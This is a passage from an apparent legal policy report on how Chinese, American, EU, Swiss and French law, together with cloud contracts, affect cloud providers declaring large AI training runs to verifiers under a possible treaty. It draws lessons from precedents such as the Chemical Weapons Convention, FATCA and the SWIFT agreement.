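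A serious breach of the rules on exporting important data carries a fine of up to 10 million yuan. A provider that holds such data must also periodically assess its risks and report on them, even if it exports none of it. Detailed rules on this took effect on 20 August 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules*.

Having the verifier's staff read the records in China may avoid the export procedures. China Briefing reports the official view that no export takes place if a foreign entity's employees look at data while in China and do not send it abroad. Article 36 would still apply to law enforcement officers, because it restricts who receives the data, regardless of where they read it. The staff would also have to report something to the verifier, and any data in that report would leave China.

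### State secrets and espionage

A provider can, at least in principle, look up important data in a catalogue, but state secrets are more dangerous because it may not know that it holds any. The Data Security Law leaves state secrets to the State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, which forbids sending secret material abroad without official approval. Government bodies decide what is secret, and the categories include economic development and science and technology as well as defence.

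Checking the records for secrecy markings is not enough to protect the provider. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, illegally providing state secrets or intelligence to organisations outside China is a crime, normally punishable by five to ten years in prison. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court ruled that the article covers unmarked material if the person providing it knew or should have known that it concerned national security and interests. The article applies to foreign organisations of every kind, so Route B offers no protection against it.

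Officials may also classify information after it has been disclosed. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for helping his employer buy a database on Chinese oil wells. The defence argued that the authorities had classified the database only after the sale. A provider could face a similar accusation over a declaration that looked routine when it was filed, particularly if officials later decided that the total computing capacity was secret.

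The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, adds to the risk because it covers illegally providing foreign organisations with documents or data "related to national security and interests", even if they are not classified. The law does not define those interests precisely, and a list of China's largest AI training runs could plausibly relate to them.

The provider needs an official answer before it files, and must be able to rely on that answer later. A Chinese implementing law could give the authorities 30 days to object to a record and protect providers that file after clearance. Without a deadline, officials could hold a record back indefinitely by saying they were still reviewing it, and a verifier would struggle to tell a careful review from an attempt to hide a project.

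### The decrees of April 2026

These secrecy and export laws concern what leaves China. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two decrees that also affect companies elsewhere.

**Decree 834**, on the security of supply chains, took effect on 7 April. The law firm Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* summarises Article 13 as a ban on unauthorised investigations of supply chains in China. The firm's own translation of the article is narrower, allowing officials to act against information-gathering that breaks another Chinese law, regulation or rule. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) also reads the article as restating existing bans, and considers ordinary due diligence unlikely to fall under it. Existing bans can still lead to large fines. In 2023 the American investigations firm Mintz Group was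 fined about $1.5 million, reportedly over work on Xinjiang.

Article 14 lets the Chinese government investigate and retaliate against discriminatory measures that harm the country's supply chains, explicitly including those by international organisations. A treaty among American allies that required declarations only of Chinese tenants would be an obvious target. Article 15 allows action against foreign companies that "interrupt normal transactions" with Chinese ones or discriminate against them, if this harms or threatens supply-chain security.

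**Decree 835**, in force since 13 April, deals with foreign states that apply their laws improperly outside their own territory. The Ministry of Justice decides which measures are improper by asking, among other things, whether they violate international law and whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign state. Once it has identified a measure as improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, reads this as covering organisations and individuals both inside and outside China. The decree has three main tools:

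- The ministry can issue a prohibition order that forbids a particular company or person to comply with the measure. A company that disobeys may face fines, trade restrictions and limits on its data transfers.
- The government can put foreign companies and individuals that promote or take part in the measure on a *malicious entity list*. It can then freeze their assets in China, and ban Chinese companies from dealing with them or giving them data. These sanctions can extend to companies they control.
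- Chinese citizens and companies can sue anyone who harms them by carrying out the measure.

The ministry has already used the decree against demands for information. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* describes two announcements, in May and August 2026, about EU investigations into foreign subsidies at Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, and the retailer JD.com. In the August announcement, the ministry accepted that the EU could investigate JD.com. A ministry spokesperson said it objected to demands for extensive and unnecessary information about operations in China, but the announcement did not specify which information. A provider asked to declare its Chinese sites and tenants would likewise have to guess which information the ministry would object to.

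The EU cases also show that an international verifier under Route B could not safely assume the decree covers only measures by states. Article 3 refers to measures by "a foreign state", in the translation of Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), but the ministry applied the decree to the EU, which is not a state.

It is hard to predict how often China will punish companies. As of late August, the ministry had publicly issued no prohibition orders and the malicious entity list had no known entries. Debevoise says that China has used its older countermeasures relatively rarely, but Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) reports that China added 67 names to an older blacklist, the unreliable entity list, in 2025, compared with three in 2024. Companies also risk being sued. A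 2024 case under a related law in the Nanjing Maritime Court was settled for 99.7 million yuan.

### A data center in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian provider rents 1,000 American chips to a Singapore company whose parent is in Hangzhou. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 puts pressure on the provider to find out where the parent is headquartered and, at this volume, to apply for a licence. The provider can ask about the parent, report the Singapore company to BIS, or end the contract, and each step raises a different problem under Chinese law.

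*Asking* about ownership is the least dangerous step, because the provider's own records are in Malaysia, outside Article 36 of the Data Security Law, and the question resembles normal due diligence. The parent faces more risk. If it sends documents stored in Hangzhou, knowing that they will go to BIS, Chinese officials might treat that as giving data to foreign law enforcement without approval. The parent may also have to report the American restriction to the Ministry of Commerce within 30 days under Article 5 of the ministry's 2021 blocking rules (China Justice Observer, *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures*, 2021). Those rules cover foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with third countries, which fairly describes this situation.

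*Reporting* the tenant to BIS becomes unlawful under Decree 835 if the Ministry of Justice identifies the US rule as improper. The ministry could say that the origin of the chips is too weak a connection between the United States and a building in Malaysia. The provider might not find out in time, because the decree allows but does not require the ministry to publish its findings. The provider also could not ask for an exemption. Debevoise points out that only Chinese citizens and organisations may apply, though these include the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies.

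Morgan Lewis considers ending the contract the highest-risk decision under the new framework, because it can lead to action under both decrees and a lawsuit by the tenant or its parent. Debevoise thinks Article 15 of Decree 834 could support retaliation against companies that refuse to sell to Chinese customers because of foreign export controls.

The provider's exposure depends mainly on whether it has assets, staff or suppliers in China. If it has none, it can probably accept the Chinese risk to keep its supply of American chips. A multinational with a Shanghai office is in a much worse position because either government can seriously damage it.

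A provider can reduce the risk by asking all its tenants the same questions before they sign. This makes it harder to accuse the provider of discrimination, and turning down a new customer interrupts no existing transaction. A Malaysian law requiring every data center to identify its tenants would help more, because the provider would be obeying the state where it operates, which has a far stronger connection to the data center than the United States does. But forwarding the answers to BIS would remain a separate act, and a Chinese court could hear a claim about it regardless of Malaysian law.

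### What a treaty could change

Several of these obstacles would shrink if China joined a treaty on declarations. Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets companies follow a treaty's own conditions for sending personal information abroad. The 2021 blocking rules do not apply to foreign measures provided for in treaties China has joined. The Ministry of Commerce issued its first order under those rules on 2 May 2026. The ministry forbade compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese oil companies but said the order did not affect China's international obligations, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

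Decree 835 has no such exemption. Its first test is whether a measure violates international law, so the Ministry of Justice would find it hard to condemn a report that China had agreed to by treaty. The ministry could still object if the United States demanded more fields than the treaty listed. China would also need legislation covering important data and state secrets, because a general duty to report does not specify which classified or listed information a provider may release.

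| Route | Barred | Needs approval | What China could permit under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: provider to foreign government | State secrets; reports under a measure the Ministry of Justice has identified as improper, unless a Chinese provider obtains an exemption | Every entry stored in mainland China | Regular reports of listed fields, with standing approval |
| **B**: provider to international organisation | State secrets; reports under an identified measure, as on Route A | Important data; in practice every entry, because the verifier's status is uncertain | The same reports, or inspections of the records in China |
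| **C**: provider to Chinese authority, then verifier | First step: nothing, if a law requires the report and officials handle secrets securely | Second step: the government decides what to release | Transfer of listed fields by the authority |

Route C fits Chinese law best, as it does EU law. The provider never deals with a foreign body, so it needs no approval under Article 36 and doesn't have to judge what is secret. China would still need a statute for the first step, in which the provider reports to a Chinese authority. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep user information secret, and Article 38 of the Data Security Law allows government bodies to collect data only for their legal duties and forbids them from illegally passing on confidential business information. The statute should therefore name the authority, list the data fields and authorise the authority to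 send them to the verifier. China already has a comparable arrangement for chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

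## Contracts, trade secrets and other secrecy laws

Tenant consent would remove several of the obstacles in American and EU law, and a provider would normally obtain it in the rental contract. Today, however, providers mostly promise in these contracts not to disclose tenants' information. Where no statute forbids a declaration, as when an American provider reports to an allied government, these promises may be the main legal obstacle.

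### What cloud contracts protect

Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), promises in its June customer agreement not to disclose a tenant's content to any government or third party unless the law or a governmental body's binding order requires it. Content means what the tenant uploads and anything the tenant computes from it, so the specimen record contains no content.

The agreement's definition of content excludes account information, such as names, email addresses and billing details, which AWS's privacy notice covers instead. According to ConductAtlas, a service that analyses companies' terms, AWS may disclose this information when it considers disclosure reasonably necessary, even if no law requires it.

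Chip counts, sites and dates fit neither category well. Account information is information the tenant provides, whereas AWS produces usage figures by metering its own machines. An older AWS contract, published as an exhibit to a securities filing, had a separate clause on usage data, which it called "Service Attributes". The 2026 agreement has no such clause, and its confidentiality clause protects only AWS's information. A tenant that signed the standard text would therefore struggle to show that AWS had promised to keep the tenant's chip count secret.

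That confidentiality clause could also be a problem for tenants if a treaty required them to file declarations themselves. It bars them from disclosing non-public information about AWS's technology or business during the contract and for five years afterwards, with no exception for disclosures the law requires. Courts would probably excuse a tenant that was obeying a statute, but not one that volunteered details of the cluster it rents.

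Google's terms (Google, 2026) protect information that either party discloses to the other if it is marked confidential or would normally be considered confidential. A tenant's order for 16,000 chips qualifies. Information the recipient develops independently is not confidential, so Google could argue that usage figures from its own meters are exempt. That argument is weak for a dedicated cluster, where the tenant specified the number of chips and the dates. The tenant's name has less protection, since Google may use it in promotional materials.

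Google's *Cloud Privacy Notice* permits disclosure of entries about individuals, such as contact persons and IP addresses, if Google believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to comply with the law or an "enforceable governmental request". A request that Google was free to refuse would not qualify. The notice also permits disclosure to protect the public from harm, but this ground, like the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, would hardly cover routine reports.

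According to Lu, Microsoft discloses customer data only in response to valid legal process, such as a subpoena or court order. In recent years, its standard data protection addendum has also protected other data that count as the customer's confidential information. Microsoft customers therefore have a better argument than AWS customers that their usage figures are protected.

Specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave sell much of their capacity through individually negotiated contracts. These contracts usually stay private, and a provider's lawyer would have to read each one. A customer that rents thousands of chips can insist on a clause that makes even the contract's existence confidential.

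The providers' public assurances also focus on content. According to AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, as of June 2025 no request had led AWS to give the US government any enterprise or government content stored outside the United States. That statement does not cover account or usage records, which a declaration would contain.

The terms also differ in what the provider must do before it discloses anything:

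| Terms | Telling the tenant | Contesting the demand |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, standard agreement | Required for content, unless notice would be illegal | No duty in the agreement |
| Google, standard terms | Reasonable efforts to notify before disclosure, with exceptions for investigations and danger to life | Reasonable efforts to comply with the tenant's requests about opposing disclosure |
| Google's terms for US government buyers, published by the reseller Carahsoft | Required before disclosure, unless notice would be illegal | Reasonable efforts to send the requester to the tenant, and to object to demands that are overbroad or unlawful |

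These duties suit occasional demands. Under Google's standard terms, a provider with 200 declared tenants would have to try to send 400 notices a year and respond to any tenant that asked it to object. Under the terms for government buyers, it would also have to decide whether a report covering every large tenant was overbroad.

### Voluntary and compulsory declarations

Google may use a tenant's confidential information only to exercise its rights and carry out its obligations under the contract. A voluntary declaration does neither, so it would breach the contract. It would also breach a negotiated contract with an ordinary confidentiality clause. A voluntary declaration without content might not breach AWS's standard agreement, though the privacy notice would still apply to the personal entries.

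The damages might be small. Both companies cap their liability at roughly what the tenant paid in the previous 12 months, which would be about $46 million for the specimen job at the illustrative rental price. They also exclude lost profits, so the tenant could not recover its most likely loss, the profit it misses because a rival learned of its plans early.

Exceptions in both sets of terms make a voluntary declaration riskier than this suggests. For tenants in the EU, AWS's limits do not apply to wilful misconduct, and a court might well describe a deliberate breach that way. Google's limits do not apply when Google infringes the tenant's intellectual property rights, which its terms define to include trade secrets.

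If a law requires the declaration, the provider can usually rely on the contract's exception for legal demands. Neither AWS's nor Google's exception specifies whose law counts. AWS's refers to "the law" and to a binding order of "a governmental body". Google's covers requests made under a "governmental regulation" or other valid legal authority, which probably includes a standing duty to report.

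A court would most naturally read these words as referring to law that binds the provider. The tenant's location determines which court decides and which contract law applies. AWS uses Luxembourg law for most tenants in Europe, Malaysian law for those in Malaysia, and the law of Washington State for those in the United States and Singapore. A Luxembourg court asked to excuse a report to the US government would also have to consider the provider's duty under the Data Act to resist foreign government access that conflicts with EU or member state law.

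If BIS wrote a reporting duty into its export rules, AWS could also argue that its customers, even those of its Malaysian subsidiary, had agreed to the duty in advance. Its agreement commits both parties to follow all applicable export control laws, including those that apply to an American company. The argument is weaker if reporting is only a condition of a chip licence, since no law obliges a provider to apply for one.

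On Route B, the provider could not rely on the exception until a national law required the report.

### When a record is a trade secret

The commercially secret entries in the specimen record can qualify as trade secrets. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect trade secrets that the holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and US and EU law use much the same test. A trade secret can be a number, such as a chip count, as well as a formula or a design.

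Tenants will usually find it easier to protect the size of a job than their identity, because many companies announce their cloud partnerships. A tenant that lets Google advertise its name can hardly claim that the relationship is secret. But a tenant's identity can still be secret if the tenant has kept the deal private, for example because renting a large cluster would reveal that it is entering the AI market.

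Stock-market filings have already revealed the identities of some of the largest cloud customers. CoreWeave's prospectus for its March 2025 listing named Microsoft as the source of 62% of the company's 2024 revenue and reported that its two largest customers together accounted for 77%. The company also announced a five-year contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. US accounting rules require a listed company to report when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but the company need not name that customer and may redact sensitive terms when it files a contract.

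A rival can use such a figure to estimate how many chips the contract covers. At $2 per chip-hour, running one chip continuously for five years costs $87,600, so $11.9 billion would pay for an average of about 136,000 chips over the whole contract. A large-job record would also show where the chips were, when the tenant used them and how much computation a particular job took. These details can remain secret even if everyone knows the customer's name and total spending.

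#### Keeping the secret after disclosure

A company can give a trade secret to a government in confidence without losing it, but the government must promise confidentiality before the company submits it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled on data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that the Constitution could require compensation if the agency disclosed data submitted while a statute guaranteed secrecy. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted when the law allowed disclosure, because it knew the conditions.

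The tenant also needs protection against public records requests. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper asked for the yearly amount that each store received in food stamps, a figure similar to a tenant's usage total. The Supreme Court held that the government could withhold commercial information at least where the owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. A provider should therefore mark each declaration as confidential and get that assurance in writing, preferably in a statute.

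Under US law, American officials who disclose business secrets without authority face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. That law does not cover a foreign government's inspectors, and an international organisation's staff usually have immunity from national courts. A cloud customer whose record goes abroad would depend on the treaty's own confidentiality rules and on member states' willingness to enforce them.

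Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, disclosing a trade secret is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. A foreign government's order alone does not meet this condition. The provider therefore needs a basis in EU or national law to disclose entries about companies, as well as those about individuals.

### Swiss and French blocking laws

#### Switzerland

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime to carry out, in Switzerland and without permission, an act for a foreign state that only a public authority may perform. The standard example is gathering evidence for a foreign investigation. The article also covers acts for foreign parties and other foreign organisations, so Route B does not clearly avoid it.

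In 2021 the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had given client records to the US Justice Department. The Court distinguished information that its holder may freely hand over from non-public information that identifies third parties, which may leave the country only through official channels. A list of cloud customers seems closer to the second kind. A provider could argue that routine reports are not evidence for any proceeding, but because it would risk a prison sentence, it would be wise to consult the authorities before reporting.

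The article protects Swiss sovereignty, so the tenant cannot waive it. The Swiss government can give permission, as it did in 2013 for banks to cooperate with an American tax investigation. The banks could supply information about their business with American clients, but the clients' names had to go through official assistance between the two governments. A Swiss cloud provider might similarly be allowed to report totals directly and send customers' names through the authorities.

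Article 273 forbids anyone to make a business secret available to a foreign authority, organisation or company. It applies to secrets with a sufficient connection to Switzerland and can cover disclosures made abroad, so a provider in Virginia that reports a Basel drug company's training run might need to consider it. Unlike Article 271, Article 273 usually allows the owner of the secret to consent to disclosure, unless the Swiss state has its own interest in secrecy.

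#### France

The French blocking statute, a 1968 law widened in 1980, contains two prohibitions. Article 1 applies to French citizens and residents, and to the managers and staff of any company with an office in France. They may not give foreign public authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. Article 1 *bis* forbids anyone to request or supply such information as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, even if the information could not cause that harm.

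For routine declarations, Article 1 is the main concern. One French retailer's chip count would hardly threaten the country's essential interests, but a list of every large AI job in France might. Article 1 *bis* matters more if a verifier follows up about one suspicious tenant. Both articles are subject to international agreements, so a treaty that listed the reportable fields would largely solve the problem.

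Until then, a company that receives a foreign request must report it to a service of the economy ministry, which has a month to say whether the statute applies. Prosecutions have been very rare. The best-known conviction, which France's highest court upheld in 2007, led to a fine of €10,000. Partly for this reason, American courts often order companies to produce documents despite the statute, which the US Supreme Court held in 1987 that they may do. A provider in Paris could therefore commit a French offence by obeying a binding American order.

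### Classified tenants

Secrecy rules for government work mostly bind the tenant. An American defence contractor with classified projects must follow detailed security rules, and sometimes even the existence of a contract is classified. A standard clause in US defence contracts forbids the contractor to release even unclassified information about the work without approval, and requires it to impose a similar duty on its subcontractors, which may include the cloud provider.

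A provider that is not a subcontractor could expose a secret project by accident. A foreign analyst would learn a good deal from a declaration showing that a customer who usually rents 500 chips has suddenly rented 16,000 at a site near a weapons laboratory. Under the Espionage Act, a person who wilfully gives national defence information to someone not entitled to it faces up to ten years in prison. A provider that filed a routine form without knowing about the project would lack the necessary intent, but a provider that the customer had warned might have it.

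Only the government concerned can release classified information. When the United States accepted wider inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, under an agreement in force since 2009, it kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. A similar exclusion in an AI treaty would protect classified tenants but would also leave out some of the training runs that other members most want to know about. Chinese providers face a similar problem with state secrets.

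| Law | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty for an individual | Who can lift the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Article 271 | Anyone acting in Switzerland, usually the provider | Three years in prison, more in serious cases | The Swiss government |
| Swiss Article 273 | Provider, tenant and their employees | Three years in prison, more in serious cases | Usually the owner of the secret |
| French blocking statute | Provider and tenant, if they have an office in France, and their staff; under Article 1 *bis*, anyone | Six months in prison and €18,000; companies can be fined €90,000 | France, through a treaty |
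| US Espionage Act | Tenant, and a provider that knows enough about the work | Ten years in prison | The US government |

### Changing the contracts

#### Consent and notice

A provider could add a declaration clause to its standard terms very quickly. New AWS terms take effect when the company posts them, and a tenant accepts them by continuing to use the service. Google normally posts a material change 30 days before it takes effect, unless the law requires the change. According to its change log, Google added terms for the EU's Data Act on 9 September 2025, three days before the Act began to apply, and updated its main cloud terms five times between October 2025 and June 2026.

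This method works badly for the tenants that matter most. Google's online terms do not apply to customers that have signed a separate offline agreement, which large tenants often negotiate. Changing a negotiated contract normally requires both parties to sign, and a five-year contract signed in 2025 may run until 2030. Silence is also weaker evidence of consent than a signed clause.

To get a customer to sign, the provider would have to offer a discount or some other concession, or threaten to end the contract. AWS can end its standard contract with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with government "requests", a lower standard than it must meet to disclose content. CoreWeave could not credibly have threatened to drop a customer that supplied 62% of its revenue. Large tenants might also move to providers in countries outside the treaty.

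The clause should list the reportable fields and the recipients, and replace notice before each filing with one standing notice. Standing notice does little harm to verification, because every tenant above the threshold will know that its provider reports it. But a tenant that learns of a follow-up inquiry could delete files or move its work, so the clause should allow the provider to delay notice of an inquiry when the authority has a specific suspicion. The tenant then loses the chance to object before disclosure.

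#### Immunity for providers

A law could also protect providers that report in good faith. The Bank Secrecy Act does this for American banks that report suspicious transactions, and its protection covers claims under contracts and under state and federal law. A similar rule for declarations would override existing confidentiality clauses without renegotiation. It should apply only to the listed fields, so a provider that attached a tenant's training data would still be liable.

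Immunity under American law would not bind a court in Luxembourg, where AWS's European customers would sue. Each member state would have to pass its own immunity law, and no such law could override another country's blocking law.

Immunity also leaves the tenant to bear the loss from a leak. The 1998 US statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention gives companies in a similar position a partial remedy. They can seek compensation from the United States if the actions of the treaty organisation's staff amount to taking their property. If an AI treaty copied this rule, governments would have to pay for some of the verifier's leaks, and a single leaked training plan could be worth far more than the tenant pays to rent the chips.

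## Sending declarations through a national authority

Route C suits EU and Chinese law because the provider only has to obey a domestic statute and report to its own national authority. But the verifier then has to rely on a government for records of that government's own companies, and the government may want to protect some of those companies.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention handles declarations

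Each member of the Convention sets up a National Authority under Article VII. According to an Indian legal document published by Indian Kanoon, this office collects data, files declarations, coordinates inspections and protects confidential information. It also checks declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness, so it has a legitimate reason to question a company's figures before sending them on.

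Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the organisation may require only the minimum information it needs for its work, and the member that supplies information can designate it as confidential. In its confidentiality policy, OPCW (2017) defines three levels:

| Level | Harm that a leak could do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the treaty | General reports on verification |
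| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Chemical samples, site plans, customer lists |

Members choose the confidentiality level for their own declarations. The United States labels all the facility information it declares "protected", according to BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, part of the US regulations under the Convention.

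The policy's full wording for the last example is "a detailed list of customers, and individual quantities sold to them", which is almost exactly what a cloud provider would declare. Chemical companies routinely report quantities to the OPCW and, for trade, the countries involved, but not customer lists. Inspectors normally see those lists only during plant visits, and the lists can stay at the plant afterwards. The Convention is therefore a good precedent for reporting through a national authority but a poor one for sending customers' names abroad. A treaty that followed it closely would put sites, chip counts and dates in the declaration and leave customers' names at the provider's office for inspectors to read.

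The classification level determines how carefully recipients must handle information, but not who receives it. The Annex entitles every member to the other members' declarations, so that each can check that the others are complying. If an AI treaty copied that rule, the American and Chinese governments could read each other's lists of large training runs. An AI treaty would do better to let only the inspectors read the records, including the company entries, and to give members the inspectors' findings.

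Access within the OPCW is much narrower. Employees see confidential information only if their work requires it, whatever their rank, and the organisation logs each access. It must notify a member state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state's territory. Employees also sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. An AI verifier with the same rules would have to clear its analysts well in advance, or the notice period would delay urgent inquiries.

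The Director-General, who heads the OPCW, must investigate if a member state alleges a leak or if there are other sufficient signs of a violation. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure can count as a violation, even if nothing is disclosed. Staff under suspicion may be suspended during the investigation and disciplined afterwards. In serious cases, the Director-General can waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation.

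However, the OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, and a company cannot start the procedure itself but has to persuade a government to complain. This could be especially hard for a cloud tenant, because the provider's government would have filed the record, and the tenant might have a different government.

### How American law makes companies report

The 1998 statute that implements the Convention requires American companies to keep records and file the reports that the government needs to give the OPCW the "minimum amount of information". The text published by Counsel Stack attributes that phrase to the Confidentiality Annex. The State Department acts as the National Authority, and BIS collects the companies' declarations.

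The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse to submit a report or keep a required record. Congress originally set the maximum civil fine for this at $5,000 per violation, with up to a year in prison for knowing violations. A $5,000 fine would do little to deter a provider that feared losing a tenant with a $46 million job, so a law on cloud declarations would need much larger fines.

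The statute exempts confidential business information from public records requests. BIS's regulations define this information broadly, to include sales data, prices and any commercial use of a chemical. They also specify which boxes on each form are confidential, so companies do not have to mark those entries themselves. A cloud form could treat the chip count, dates and estimated FLOP the same way. An official who knowingly leaks protected information faces up to five years in prison, compared with one year under the general law on business secrets. Congress extended these rules to the OPCW's staff, but their immunity would normally prevent prosecution unless the Director-General waived it.

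The exceptions are broad. The government must give confidential information to the OPCW and other members as the Convention requires, and to congressional committees that ask for it in writing. It must also share the information with other federal agencies to enforce the statute "or any other law", so a tax investigator could use a chemical company's declaration.

The same exception would be more troubling for cloud declarations, because BIS also enforces the rules on who may use American chips. Using declarations to build export-control cases would weaken the constitutional argument for collecting them without a warrant. Congress should leave "or any other law" out of a statute on declarations.

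The government may also disclose protected information if it decides that doing so is in the national interest. Unless security or law enforcement needs prevent it, the National Authority must first give 30 days' notice to whoever submitted the information and, if different, to the person it concerns. Anyone who objects gets a hearing. Under a similar clause for cloud declarations, both the provider and the tenant could object.

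### American tax law and European bank records

Bank records already cross borders by Route C. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 US law, requires banks around the world to identify their American customers and report those customers' accounts to the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A bank that does not comply generally faces a 30% US tax on payments from its investments in American securities, according to Mondaq's *EU Court of Justice to Examine GDPR Compliance of FATCA-Related Bank Data*.

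This began as a Route A demand, and it put European banks in conflict with their countries' privacy laws. Governments responded by signing agreements with the United States. Under most EU members' agreements, the local tax authority enforces the law, so a bank reports to its own tax office, which sends the data to the IRS. If the United States made chip licences depend on customer reports, cloud providers might well ask their governments for the same arrangement.

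#### The Belgian rulings

Belgium's experience shows which legal problems remain when declarations go through a national authority. In 2020 a man in Belgium who was American only because he had been born in the United States complained to the Belgian data protection authority, together with an association of "accidental Americans". As PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026) explains, Belgium sends the IRS names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers, balances and investment income every year, whether or not anyone suspects the account holder of avoiding tax.

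The authority prohibited the transfers in May 2023. According to Agence Europe's *Brussels Court of Appeal overturns decision of Belgian Data Protection Authority*, the court annulled that decision in December because the authority had not adequately explained why it disagreed with its own inspectors, who had found the transfers legal.

In April 2025 a new panel at the authority again ruled against the transfers, finding them disproportionate. The Law Society of Ireland's *Belgian data transfers to US ‘breach GDPR’* reports that the panel also found that Belgium's agreement with the United States lacked the safeguards that Article 46(2)(a) of the GDPR requires and did not qualify for the public interest exception in Article 49(1)(d). The finance ministry had also told account holders too little and had never carried out the required assessment of the risks to them. The panel gave the ministry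 a year to fix the problems instead of stopping the transfers at once.

The ministry appealed again, and in late 2025 the court referred 13 questions to the EU Court of Justice, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025). The one-year deadline passed in April 2026 without an answer, and PPC Land expects a judgment in 2027 or 2028. The result is hard to predict. France's highest administrative court upheld an equivalent agreement in 2019, but the Brussels court thought the French court's reasoning was brief and noted that the EU Court had since become stricter about bulk collection of tax data.

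No bank is a party to the case. Reporting through the tax office moved the dispute from the banks to the state, which still has to justify sending the data abroad.

#### Lessons for a treaty on AI

The questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (2026) are a useful checklist for treaty drafters. One is whether the safeguards must be in the treaty itself or can also be in the national law that implements it. Drafters can avoid this uncertainty by putting the safeguards in the treaty. The Brussels court also noted that the agreement sets no time limit for keeping the data, so an AI treaty should set one.

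The agreement's $50,000 threshold is another weakness. The court described it as depending on the banks' goodwill, and a bank that prefers not to sort its accounts can report the smaller ones too. Cloud providers might do the same to be safe, so an AI treaty should forbid them to report tenants below the compute threshold.

Belgium has one defence that would not be available for a new treaty. Article 96 of the GDPR preserves agreements that member states concluded before 24 May 2016, provided they complied with the EU law of the time. If Belgium wins on that ground, the judgment will be of little help to negotiators of an AI treaty.

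Cloud declarations are easier to justify as proportionate than bank reports, because FATCA makes banks report the private finances of people whose only connection with its purpose may be their place of birth.

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) records that on 11 June 2026 the Council's presidency declined to take up Spain's proposal to protect tax exchanges in the Digital Omnibus. Wording on these exchanges entered the governments' text anyway. In late September, according to Colliander's *Spanien vill luckra upp GDPR* (2026), Spain proposed a further rule on repeated transfers by tax authorities, which explicitly mentions FATCA. A national AI authority could not rely on a rule written for tax authorities.

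### European payment records and Europol

The EU and the United States use a different kind of filter for payment records. SWIFT, a company based in Belgium, carries payment instructions between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed messages from SWIFT's American servers to trace terrorist funding. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006, and SWIFT later stopped storing messages between European banks in the United States. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement on continued US access in February 2010, and a revised one took effect that August.

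Under Article 4 of the agreement, the Treasury sends SWIFT a request and gives a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. The request must identify the categories of data, explain why the Treasury needs them and be as narrow as possible. SWIFT may not send any data until Europol confirms that the request meets these conditions. SWIFT then sends the data directly to the Treasury. In effect, this is Route A with a European check on each request.

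SWIFT supplies whole categories of messages, nearly all of them about people under no suspicion, so much of the agreement's protection applies after the transfer. Treasury analysts may search the messages only for someone whom existing evidence links to terrorism, and independent overseers, including an EU appointee, can block a search. The Treasury must delete unextracted messages within five years. It may give other agencies only information found through individual searches, not the whole database. A treaty could similarly let the verifier hold all the large-job records but require a specific reason before anyone looks at the personal entries.

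Europol's check worked badly at first. Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, made up of national data protection officials, inspected the process in November 2010 and found the requests nearly identical and too abstract for Europol to judge properly. The Treasury had supplied further details orally, on condition that nobody took notes, and Europol had approved every request. Europol also had an interest in approving them, because European police receive leads from the programme.

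Later inspections found that the requests had improved, but outsiders still struggled to check them. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, asked to read one of the supervisory body's reports. The United States objected, Europol refused access, and the Ombudsman had to close the inquiry.

This review would add little to routine declarations, because the treaty would already specify the fields. It would be more useful when the verifier asks a follow-up question, such as one about the login addresses of a suspicious tenant. The verifier should give the reviewer its reasons in writing, and the reviewer should not be an agency that benefits from the data.

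### What a national authority solves and what it leaves

The table compares Route C with a direct report to a foreign or international verifier. It assumes a treaty in force and a domestic law that requires providers to report.

| Obstacle | Effect of reporting to a national authority |
|---|---|
| Legal basis for the provider's report | Solved in the EU and China by the domestic law |
| Bans on giving information to foreign authorities | Solved for the provider, because the state decides what to send abroad |
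| Breach of contract | Mostly solved, because contracts usually allow disclosures that the law requires, though a foreign court might disagree |
| Proportionality | Remains, as the Belgian rulings show |
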